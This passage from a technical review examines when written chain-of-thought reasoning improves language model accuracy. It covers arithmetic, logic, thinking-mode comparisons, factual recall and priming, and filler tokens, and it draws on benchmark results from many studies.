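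The experiment measured the two contributions by having models write a plan and then either answer immediately or work through the plan in writing. In another condition, an external program ran the plan. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K-Hard uses the problems from GSM8K with larger numbers, and ContextHub tests logical deduction.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | GSM8K-Hard (%) | ContextHub (%) |
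|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.1 | 4.4 | 23.0 |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 19.6 | 5.5 | 55.8 |
| Plan, then written steps | 78.7 | 32.4 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.4 | 32.4 | 73.0 |
| Plan, run by an external program | 80.3 | 57.9 | 84.2 |

On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, having a plan raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy only from 32.8% to 39.3%, compared with 94.2% when it wrote out its reasoning. Sprague and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mainly helps models carry out a plan.

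The evidence on logic is mixed. On the ContextHub task in the table, the plan alone produced roughly two thirds of the gain. But the questions have three possible answers, so the direct score of 23.0% is worse than guessing, and part of the plan's gain may have come from correcting some fault in the direct answers. On another ContextHub task, which requires reasoning from effects to causes, GPT-4o mini gained 2.5 points from a plan and almost 18 from a chain of thought.

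A simple interference-avoidance account does not easily explain the arithmetic results. A plan spreads the quantities and operations over many new token positions, where the model could in principle compute the intermediate values separately. But accuracy hardly rose until the model wrote those values down. The step-communication account predicts this, because a plan without intermediate values gives later steps no results to build on. The evidence isn't decisive, since nobody had trained these models to do hidden calculations while writing a program.

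The external programs did much better than written steps on larger numbers, so models also make many mistakes when they calculate in writing. But accuracy with the programs fell from 80.3% on GSM8K to 57.9% on GSM8K-Hard, even though a Python interpreter did the arithmetic correctly. The model must have written worse plans for the larger numbers, or some of the altered problems must be flawed.

### Symbolic tasks are not always serial

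Sprague and colleagues did not test whether the tasks that gain from chain-of-thought require steps that build on one another. Their definition of "symbolic" doesn't answer this question either, because a formal problem may take one step, many independent steps or a long chain of dependent steps.

The table below sorts some of the tasks studied by Sprague and colleagues by the longest chain of dependent steps each one needs when a method does as much as possible in parallel. The chain lengths are rough estimates based on what the tasks require, not measurements, and do not come from Sprague and colleagues. The gains are averages over the 14 models in their study.

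| Task | Longest dependent chain needed | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | One or two steps | −1 |
| Coin Flip | Fixed, however many flips there are | No separate figure |
| Sorting words (part of BIG-Bench Hard) | Fixed, however many words there are | 15 for BIG-Bench Hard as a whole |
| Yes-or-no questions with unstated steps (StrategyQA) | Two or three steps | 4 |
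| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | Two or three steps | 10 |
| Questions that link several facts (MuSiQue) | A few lookups | −1 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | At most about eight operations | 52 |
| The same with larger numbers (GSM8K-Hard) | At most about eight larger operations | 31 |

Several of the symbolic tasks look serial only because people do them one step at a time. In Coin Flip, a coin starts heads up, several people each flip it or leave it alone, and the task is to determine whether it is still heads up. The answer depends only on whether the number of flips is even or odd. This is the parity problem, which is hard for models to learn directly for reasons other than depth.

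An algorithm can also sort a list in a fixed number of rounds. To sort "pear, fig, apple, plum", it can compare all six pairs at once and count how many words come before each word alphabetically. The counts are 2 for pear, 1 for fig, 0 for apple and 3 for plum, which give each word's position. Similarly, a circuit of fixed depth can multiply two numbers by forming all the digit products together and then adding them, although pupils work from digit to digit.

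In Navigate, another BIG-Bench Hard task, the model must decide whether a list of moves and turns leads back to the starting point. The direction of each move depends only on the number of quarter turns before it, so a method can find all the directions at once and then add up the moves, instead of following the route step by step as people would.

The murder mysteries also have a shallow structure, since a solver can check motive, means and opportunity for each suspect independently and then compare the results. Written reasoning still raised accuracy by about 10 points. MuSiQue questions require linking one fact to the next, but the average score fell slightly with written reasoning, from 63.5% to 62.4%.

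MuSiQue and GSM8K both require a short chain of dependent steps, but only GSM8K gained from chain-of-thought. Its steps are arithmetic, whereas MuSiQue's involve finding facts. GSM8K-Hard has the same chains of operations as GSM8K but larger numbers, and average direct accuracy was 13% on it, compared with 32% on GSM8K. So the number of dependent steps does not reliably predict the gain unless one also considers how hard each step is for the model.

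None of the tasks in the table clearly needs more depth than one forward pass provides, so we can infer little about inherently serial tasks from their gains. A weaker version of the step-communication account could still be true. A model may have enough layers in principle but have learned to use only some of them for a given calculation, so eight operations may be too many even for a deep model. A similar explanation, the learnability account, is that the model has had too little practice with direct answers.

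Some symbolic tasks, such as entity tracking, may come closer to the theoretical limit. In entity tracking, a model follows the state of several things through a series of changes, which resembles following five shuffled objects. But the published averages combine such tasks with sorting and Coin Flip, so they cannot show whether the most serial tasks gain the most.

### Scores near the top or bottom of the scale

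Tasks that models already do well on without reasoning cannot gain much from it. GPT-4o answered 98.1% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, without reasoning. CommonsenseQA and MuSiQue had more room to improve, with average direct scores of 79% and 64%. Some of their questions may have doubtful answer keys, which would put the practical maximum below 100%, but this is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

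Percentage points can also make an improvement look small when few errors remain. On the knowledge datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 88.8% with reasoning, which cut its errors by almost a third.

Written steps may also fail to help when a task is too hard for the model. GPQA is one possible case. Another is the logic games from a law school entrance exam, which ask, for instance, for a timetable that satisfies several rules. These problems are formal and take many steps, but written steps raised average accuracy only from 26% to 28%, where guessing among five options gives 20%. Models of that period could not solve the puzzles even in writing, so the small gain is little evidence of whether the puzzles require steps that build on one another.

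### Multiple choice and memorized answers

Most of the datasets that gained little use multiple choice, while GSM8K, GSM8K-Hard and MATH ask for a number or an expression. This matters because guessing hides part of any improvement. Suppose a model can work out a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the others among $m$ options. Its expected accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, increasing the share of questions it can answer without guessing from 30% to 80% raises its accuracy from 47.5% to 85%. A true improvement of 50 points therefore appears as 37.5 points.

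This effect is too small to explain the pattern. Multiple-choice questions show large gains when they involve calculation. On MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46.8% to 88.4% with chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought did not improve scores on MuSiQue, which asks for short written answers. On BiGGen Bench, where models write free responses and another model grades them, Sprague and colleagues found that asking for a plan first brought only a mild improvement.

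Models may also have seen benchmark questions in training. A model that has memorized an answer can give it directly, which makes written reasoning look less useful than it is. Sprague and colleagues consider this unlikely to change their conclusions, partly because direct scores on GSM8K-Hard were too low to suggest much memorization. A model could instead have memorized a worked solution, which would help it more when it writes out its reasoning. The survey covers many datasets and older models, which reduces these risks somewhat, but either effect remains possible.

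### How hard the model tries to answer directly

The gain from chain-of-thought is measured against a model's score when it answers directly, and that score depends on the prompt. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) asked models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. The justification came too late to affect the answer, but the instruction to justify it still raised accuracy in about 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, rose from 19.8% to 28.7% on problems from the AMC 8, a mathematics competition for younger pupils.

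The model did no reasoning before answering, so the change in the prompt alone must have caused these gains. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning elsewhere may therefore come from telling the model to treat the question as a problem to work out. Baselines also differ between studies, which makes a gain of a few points hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.0% on MMLU Pro when answering directly in the tests by Sprague and colleagues, but 27.5% in those by Sin and colleagues.

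On GSM8K, however, asking for a later justification changed the scores of ten open models by at most about two points. Their direct accuracy was between 11% and 47%. These models included Qwen3.5, which is newer than any model in the 2024 study, so newer models can also have difficulty answering these problems without written steps.

Sin and colleagues obtained direct scores between about 30% and 50% on GPQA from Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The scores near 24% in the earlier study may therefore reflect its test procedure as well as the difficulty of the questions.

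### More computation

A chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount, for example by combining direct answers to several prompts, so they don't count the small gains outside mathematics and logic as a success for chain of thought.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured the extra computation that reasoning takes. They had small Qwen3 models choose the better of two chatbot responses, both with *thinking mode*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, and without it. In the "Chat Hard" part, the responses differ subtly. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model were as follows.

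| Method | Accuracy on Chat Hard (%) | Computation relative to a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.1 | 1.0 |
| Several direct answers combined | 61.7 | 3.0 |
| Direct answer with a written rubric | 68.9 | 1.3 |
| Direct answer after seven examples | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Thinking mode | 78.8 | 1.9 |

Combining several answers used more computation than thinking did and helped much less, so extra computation alone did not produce the gain from thinking here. But repeated answers use computation poorly, because each one starts again from the question. A better test would let the model use extra computation within one answer, without writing informative text.

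### Steps too easy to write down

A model may also not need written steps because it can do each one without writing it out. Sprague and colleagues give this explanation for StrategyQA, whose questions take several easy steps. Whether a step is easy depends on the model. On MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gained 42 points from reasoning, whereas the 70-billion-parameter version, which already answered 82% of them correctly without it, gained only 12.

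Which tasks benefit from written steps therefore depends partly on what current models cannot yet do in one pass. Elementary arithmetic has the same serial structure for both Llama models, so that structure cannot explain why their gains differ. The larger model has more layers, greater width and probably better-learned methods, and we can't tell from this comparison which of these matters.

### Switching thinking on and off

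Many newer models have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off. Comparing the two modes gives better evidence than comparing separate models because the weights stay fixed. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the written reasoning, because developers train these models for both modes and may train one more thoroughly, and the prompt format can also differ.

Researchers have compared the modes on several tasks outside the usual mathematics benchmarks. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) tested models on classifying the sentiment of short texts. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) used tasks about the letters in a string. The table shows some of these papers' results alongside those of Jayarao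 and colleagues.

| Task | Model | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to reasoning problems | Qwen3-4B | 77.1 | 96.1 |
| Judging subtly different chat responses | Qwen3-4B | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Film reviews, two classes | Qwen3-32B | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Product reviews, five classes | Qwen3-32B | 75.7 | 74.9 |
| Emotions, 27 classes | Qwen3-32B | 34.7 | 41.6 |
| Beliefs about beliefs (HiToM) | Qwen3-8B | 55.8 | 48.1 |
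| Beliefs about beliefs (HiToM) | Qwen3-32B | 58.6 | 68.0 |
| Mental states in conversations (ToMATO) | Qwen3-32B | 73.2 | 71.4 |
| Palindromes, no examples | Qwen3.6-27B | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| Palindromes, four examples | Qwen3.6-27B | 95.2 | 88.6 |

The sentiment scores are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, and the others are accuracies.

The gain on subtle chat responses is much larger than most gains that Sprague and colleagues found outside mathematics and logic. This may be because Qwen3 was trained to reason, while their 2024 study used prompts with models that lacked such training. Model size also mattered, as the smallest Qwen3 model gained only 2 points on Chat Hard and remained below 50%, the score expected from guessing.

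### Choosing among emotions

Huang and Wang compared models with and without thinking, and found that thinking raised scores on classifying text into 27 emotions for six of the seven models when the prompts contained no examples. This task doesn't obviously require steps that build on one another, because a method could compare the text with each label independently and choose the best match. The gain therefore doesn't fit the view that written steps help only by passing results to later steps. Having many similar labels might cause interference, though the experiment did not test that. Huang and Wang suggest that deliberation helps models weigh subtle cues, such as those that distinguish disappointment from sadness.

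Magistral had the largest gain, from 22.0% to 38.0%. Its score without thinking was the lowest of the seven models, which may explain part of the gain. On five-class product reviews, the effect of thinking ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 12. Two-class film reviews left little room for improvement, since every model scored at least 94% without thinking.

In Huang and Wang's most striking result, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 19.9 points lower on film reviews than DeepSeek-V3, the base model it was trained from. The additional training, rather than the reasoning text, could explain this gap, which also disappeared when the prompt contained examples. When the same model ran with and without thinking, thinking slightly improved the film review score in five of seven cases, so these data do not show that reasoning generally harms simple classification.

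### Beliefs about beliefs

The HiToM questions ask where one character thinks another character thinks an object is, with up to four levels of belief. Simple cases have a shortcut, even though the questions seem to require many steps that build on one another. If everyone can see who is in the room, the answer is where the object was after the last move that all the characters in the question witnessed. Extra levels then add characters to check but don't make the chain of steps longer. Stories in which characters deceive one another can be more complicated.

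Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on HiToM by 8 points and raised Qwen3-32B's by 9. The answer format had an even larger effect. HiToM normally lists the possible places as options. When Gong and colleagues removed them, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with thinking on and fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with it off, so the apparent harm from thinking became an advantage of about 12 points. They report that the thinking model often searched for reasons to support one of the options instead of working out the answer from the story.

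More reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Some of those errors may be an artefact, because the experiments limited output to 2,048 tokens where possible, which is roughly the same length. A model cut off mid-reasoning would be marked wrong even if it hadn't reached a wrong conclusion.

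Another result is consistent with this suspicion. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it reached 70.6%, higher than in either normal mode. Stopping early may prevent the model from abandoning a correct answer, as they argue, but it also ensures that the model answers before the limit.

### Comparing letters

A string can be checked for being a palindrome by comparing the first letter with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on, all at the same time. This is harder for a language model because one token may contain several letters. Writing out the letters could therefore help the model, even though the comparisons do not depend on one another.

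Thinking improved Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy when the prompt contained no examples but reduced it when the prompt contained one or four. With four examples, the model recognized 77% of true palindromes with thinking on and 91% with it off, and it rejected nearly all non-palindromes in both modes. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B's performance on the four tasks where it already scored near the maximum.

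Larni and colleagues caution that their comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning from those of prompt format, output length and, for some models, training. Different weights cannot explain the reversal within Qwen3.6-27B. One possible cause is that the examples showed questions followed by answers without reasoning, leading the model to reason less carefully before answering.

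## Why reasoning helps recall single facts

Recalling who wrote a book doesn't seem to involve steps that build on one another. If written reasoning helps only when later steps need earlier results, it shouldn't help with questions about single facts. The 2024 results were roughly consistent with this, since much of the gain on academic questions came from those with an equals sign. But newer models, which developers have trained to reason at length, do answer single-fact questions better when they reason first.

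In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) compared three reasoning language models with and without reasoning on three tests. Most questions in two of the tests, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, ask for one fact, and the models had to answer from memory. The third test, MATH, contains competition problems. The table gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

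| Model | TriviaQA (%) | Natural Questions (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 → 60.1 | 24.6 → 30.7 | 25.9 → 80.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 → 55.1 | 23.1 → 28.0 | 71.6 → 85.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 → 12.7 | 6.8 → 7.4 | 65.5 → 64.9 |

GPT-OSS-20B gained far more on mathematics than on recall, but Olmo gained almost as much on TriviaQA as on MATH. The true benefit on MATH may be larger than measured, because a model that has to leave its reasoning section empty can still work through the problem in its answer. Even so, a gain of 14 or 15 points on trivia is hard to explain if reasoning helps only with steps that build on one another.

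### A hundred tries at each question

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated where such gains come from. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B without web search, with reasoning on and off, on two sets of 1,000 questions. The first set, SimpleQA-Verified, contains difficult questions with short answers, such as what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The second, EntityQuestions, contains questions made by inserting names into templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?".

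They sampled 100 answers to each question and calculated *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that gets a question right in 5 of 100 samples has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@10 of about 42%. The advantage of reasoning persisted and often widened as $k$ grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of $k$. If reasoning only made likely answers more likely, its advantage should have shrunk, because with enough samples the model would produce those answers without it. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives models access to facts they would otherwise almost never produce.

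However, varied guesses can also raise pass@k. A model that guesses a different year each time will eventually give the right one, so a high pass@100 doesn't by itself show that the model remembers the fact. The researchers reduced this problem on EntityQuestions by choosing question types with many possible answers.

They then checked whether the gain came from a minority of questions that do need several steps. SimpleQA-Verified labels 903 of its 1,000 questions as needing only one lookup. Gekhman and colleagues counted a question as complex if its labels said that it had multiple steps or required reasoning. They summarized the benefit as the average relative improvement in pass@k, with more weight on larger $k$. If $a_k$ is pass@k with reasoning on and $b_k$ is pass@k with reasoning off, the summary is

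$$\Omega = \frac{1}{5050} \sum_{k=1}^{100} k \left( \frac{a_k}{b_k} - 1 \right)$$

where 5,050 is the sum of the weights.

They found no evidence of a larger benefit on complex questions. The 95% confidence intervals for simple and complex questions overlapped, and for Gemini-2.5-Pro the interval for complex questions included zero. The researchers caution that there were few complex questions and that a proper test would need simple and complex versions of the same question. The result doesn't rule out a sizeable extra benefit on complex questions, but there were too few of them to account for the overall gain, and the EntityQuestions templates contain no multi-step questions.

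### Replacing the reasoning with "Let me think."

A chain of thought gives a model both more token positions and more information. To separate the effects of the two, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer. The table shows the model's accuracy on a single try.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
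|---|---|---|
| None (reasoning off) | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The last row leaves out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second, so it isn't exactly comparable with the other rows. But even if the model had answered all the omitted questions correctly, the meaningless text would still account for about 60% of the single-try gain on SimpleQA-Verified and 75% on EntityQuestions. At larger values of $k$, the meaningless text fell further short of real reasoning.

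Gekhman and colleagues also tried a single "Let me think." with reasoning on, to check whether the model simply works better in that mode whatever the reasoning contains, for example because it had more training in it. Repeating the phrase gave consistently better results, which they attribute to the additional computation. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, results improved only up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

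The control with a single copy may also hurt performance because such a short text is unfamiliar. A model trained to answer after hundreds of tokens of reasoning has probably seen very few examples with only three words. Unfamiliarity could also explain why extremely long repetition hurts. The experiment shows that length affects this model's performance, but not exactly what the model does with the extra positions.

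The repeated words let the model do more computation in parallel, but they do not add serial depth. The experimenters fixed the text, so the model could not write down a result and read it back in at the first layer. Gekhman and colleagues describe additional tokens as a way around the depth limit of a forward pass, but that applies to tokens the model chooses itself. The interference-avoidance account predicts a benefit from more parallel computation, although the experiment does not show that computations were disturbing one another without the repeated words.

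### A list of related facts

When Gemini-2.5-Flash reasoned about simple questions, it listed candidate answers, proposed searches and recalled related facts, but rarely wrote anything like a derivation. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that recalling related facts made the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call *factual priming*. They compare it to a 1975 theory of human memory in which thinking of one concept partly activates related concepts.

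To test this, they used another model to extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed facts that only repeated the question, or that stated the correct answer or the model's own answer as the answer to the question. They then gave the remaining facts to Gemini-2.5-Flash, either in the prompt with reasoning off or in place of its reasoning with reasoning on. As a control, they replaced each list of facts with meaningless sentences of similar length.

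The facts did considerably better than the meaningless sentences in both cases. With reasoning off, the short list of facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k that full reasoning had produced. With reasoning on, it did better still, and on EntityQuestions it matched full reasoning while using far fewer tokens. The lists and their controls were about the same length, so extra computation cannot explain the difference.

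One example asks for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed ten kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts it had listed, except for the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. It again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig's (2026) summary of the work, describes the first nine kings as a warm-up for recalling the tenth.

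Dependent steps are harder to rule out in this example than in most. Someone who knows the kings in order but has never memorized their numbers has to count through them to find the tenth, and each name is a cue for the next. The list also shows which kings can be ruled out. A question about Pennington's year of induction offers nothing similar to work through. In its reasoning, the model only restated the question and planned a search, and repetitions of "Let me think." were enough to change its answer from an incorrect 2019 to the correct 2018.

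The filter kept facts that mentioned the answer in some other connection, so the model could still have picked the answer out of the list. When Gekhman and colleagues removed every fact containing the answer, performance fell somewhat but stayed well above that of the meaningless control. So priming doesn't depend entirely on seeing the answer, although some of its measured effect probably does.

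A second experiment fits this explanation but is less well controlled. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write facts that might help answer a question, then gave those facts to a second model whose weights were fixed. Both models also saw a small, incomplete set of retrieved facts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the written facts raised average accuracy from 24.4% to 31.3% on three sets of questions that link several facts. On the single-fact questions of TriviaQA, accuracy rose only from 51.6% to 54.0%. The training rewarded the first model whenever the second answered correctly, which doesn't discourage the first model from simply writing the answer.

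### When the recalled facts are wrong

If the content of the reasoning helps, false facts in it should make a correct answer less likely. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact extracted from the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of chains with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

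Models make more mistakes of every kind on obscure topics, which could explain much of this difference. The researchers therefore also compared chains for the same question. They plotted accuracy after false facts against accuracy after correct ones, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. Random error in measuring accuracy after correct facts also pulls a slope below 1, so these slopes are weaker evidence than they appear. Choosing only chains whose facts were all correct raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

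Reasoning can also make a model miss a question that it would have answered correctly without reasoning. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B's answers to TriviaQA with thinking off and on. Thinking corrected a wrong answer on 11.7% of the questions and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 7.5%, for a net gain of about 4 points. Some answers would have changed in both directions just from sampling the model twice. But the reasoning behind the new errors often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure", which suggests that second-guessing led the model to abandon the right answer.

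### Facts that a model has stored but cannot reach

Priming can work only if the model has learned the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this by measuring storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in 13 models. It counts a fact as *encoded* if the model can supply it, without reasoning, when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. A model *knows* the fact only if it also answers four ordinary questions about it correctly more than half the time, without that text. Two questions follow the direction of the original sentence ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reverse it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

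Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, and still failed on 11–12% with it. The test for encoding itself demonstrates something like priming, because the model produces the fact after reading related text that doesn't contain the answer.

The gains in percentage points were largest where direct recall was worst, but there were also more failures to correct there. The last column of the table below therefore gives the share of failures that reasoning corrected, calculated from the published figures.

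| Model and type of question | Known without reasoning (%) | Gain (points) | Share of failures corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro, popular facts | 84.6 | 11.3 | 73 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, rare facts | 63.3 | 20.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5, original direction | 82.9 | 12 | 70 |
| GPT-5, reverse direction | 74.0 | 19 | 73 |

By this measure, reasoning was less effective on rare facts than on popular ones, and about equally effective on forward and reverse questions. The larger gains on rare and reversed facts therefore show that the models couldn't recall as many of them without reasoning, not that reasoning is especially good at finding them. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the forward ones, so the models could recognize answers that they couldn't produce.

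Calderon and colleagues considered three reasons why reasoning might help. It could make answers more varied, so that one of several tries is more likely to be right. It could also let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it find the stored fact. The models trained to reason became more consistent as well as more accurate, which counts against the first explanation because more varied answers would not make a model consistently correct. This finding also makes it less likely that the pass@k results come only from varied guessing.

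The evidence against inference is less direct. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall without it, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. We would expect this if reasoning mainly helps models find stored facts. But a model that hasn't learned a fact often hasn't learned related facts either, so inference would produce a similar pattern. Calderon and colleagues prefer recall as the explanation because the questions don't require complex deduction.

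Training models to reason also seems to matter. When the researchers only prompted Gemma 3 models to think step by step, the models were more likely to get at least one of several tries right but became less consistent. This could be one reason the 2024 studies, which prompted models that had no such training, found so little benefit on knowledge questions.

Reasoning alone cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, state this as an inequality. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question $c$, $\hat{p}$ the trained model and $\hat{R}$ its final response. Then

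$$I(A; \hat{R} \mid c) \le I(A; \hat{p} \mid c)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However long the model reasons, its response can't reveal more about the answer than its weights do. Zhao and colleagues also found that once a model was reasoning, making it reason for longer usually brought little. At its highest effort setting, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy.

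### One fact compared with several

If dependent steps add to the benefit of reasoning, questions that link several facts should gain more than questions about one. FRAMES is a set of such linked questions. One example is which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. The model has to find the year before it can look for the album. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a difference, by proving that written intermediate steps reduce the capacity a transformer needs for a chain of lookups to the level it needs for a single lookup.

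Zhao and colleagues compared models with and without thinking on FRAMES and on SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleQA-Verified comes.

| Model | SimpleQA (%) | Gain (points) | FRAMES (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 21.3 | 14.6 → 64.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 7.1 | 22.0 → 47.1 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 9.8 | 16.9 → 32.8 | 15.9 |
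| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 2.9 | 50.4 → 52.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | −0.5 | 8.3 → 17.0 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | −0.6 | 8.6 → 18.3 | 9.7 |

Five of the six models gained more from reasoning on FRAMES than on SimpleQA-Verified. This supports the step-communication account more strongly than the results on the small set of complex questions in SimpleQA-Verified did. The two Qwen models gained only on FRAMES, perhaps because they had never learned most of the facts in SimpleQA.

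But GPT-5's 50-point gain exaggerates the difference, because the prompt told it to answer only when sure, and it declined 75% of the FRAMES questions when thinking was off. Among the questions it answered, thinking raised accuracy from 58% to 81% on FRAMES and from 45% to 74% on SimpleQA, a slightly larger gain on single facts. Leaving out the declined questions isn't entirely fair either, because a model that can't find the first fact in a chain should decline.

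A simpler explanation for Claude Sonnet 4's small gain on FRAMES may be that it wrote out steps even with thinking off. Its prompt left room for this by asking for the answer on a separate line after "Answer:". Its accuracy of 50.4% without thinking, far above that of any other model, is some evidence that it did.

Reasoning has no consistent effect on other sets of linked questions. Ying and colleagues tested models that also received some retrieved facts, and found that reasoning changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy by −2.7 points on HotpotQA, +3.6 on MuSiQue and +26.4 on Bamboogle, all of which require several facts. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose by 9.2 points. The number of facts a question needs is therefore a poor predictor of the gain, even if writing does help with lookups that depend on one another. The section on the composition of facts covers whether a model can do two lookups in a row without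 writing the first result.

### What the three accounts can explain

These results are hard to explain if, as the strict step-communication account holds, written steps help by adding serial depth. A question that takes a person one step may need several operations inside the network, such as working out who a description refers to before retrieving a date, but that wouldn't explain why fixed filler helps.

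Priming fits a wider version of the account, in which information travels through the text from one step to the next. The model writes a fact and reads it in later passes, which improves the answer even though the answer doesn't follow logically from that fact. For example, a band's home city doesn't imply where the band first played, but recalling the city may make the venue's name easier to retrieve. The wider version explains why the content of a chain matters, but it no longer predicts that the benefit depends on how serial the task is. A parallelizable task, or one with a single step, can benefit whenever related text would make the answer easier to find.

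Conversely, the interference-avoidance account can explain why a model benefits from extra positions filled with meaningless words, but not why a list of true facts helps more than filler of the same length. The filler result is also specific to one model and one kind of task. In tests by He and colleagues, Qwen3 models gained nothing from filler when they had to follow a series of rotations.

The learnability account explains why a model can fail to recall a fact it has stored. A model learns most facts by predicting the next word of a document from the preceding sentences, and a bare question provides none of that context. Writing related facts may recreate enough of the context for the model to retrieve the answer. If so, a model trained on bare questions should depend less on this step.

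In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions immediately, rewarding correct answers. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training set, so the models could not improve by learning the tested facts. Accuracy on Natural Questions still rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. Prompting the original models to reason step by step helped less, and not in every case.

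After training, one or two tries often did as well as 16 or 32 tries had before. The original models could usually produce the same answers within 256 tries, so training had mostly made those answers more likely. For many facts, then, a written chain of thought compensates for poor direct recall that further training can improve. On SimpleQA, however, none of the training methods brought a meaningful gain, probably because models of this size so rarely produced a correct answer that there was almost nothing to reward.

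## Whether blank tokens can replace written steps

A chain of thought gives a model both written results it can read and extra token positions. On questions about single facts, the extra positions alone produced much of the gain. To test whether the same is true of tasks with several steps, researchers put *filler tokens* with no relevant content, such as dots or numbers counting upwards, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same whatever the model works out, so a gain from it can't come from reading a written result.

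### Why dots add room but not depth

The model cannot use a dot to return a result to the bottom layer, so filler adds no serial depth, and a transformer with filler stays within TC⁰. Pfau and colleagues show this by counting gates. A fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size can imitate a transformer that reads $N$ tokens. Suppose it needs $N^3$ gates. If a question has $n$ tokens and the experimenter adds $n^2$ dots, $N$ is at most $2n^2$, so the circuit needs at most

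$$(2n^2)^3 = 8n^6$$

gates. That is a much larger circuit, but its size is still polynomial and its depth hasn't changed. The argument breaks down only if the number of dots grows faster than any polynomial. With $2^n$ dots, a question of 100 tokens would need more than $10^{30}$ of them.

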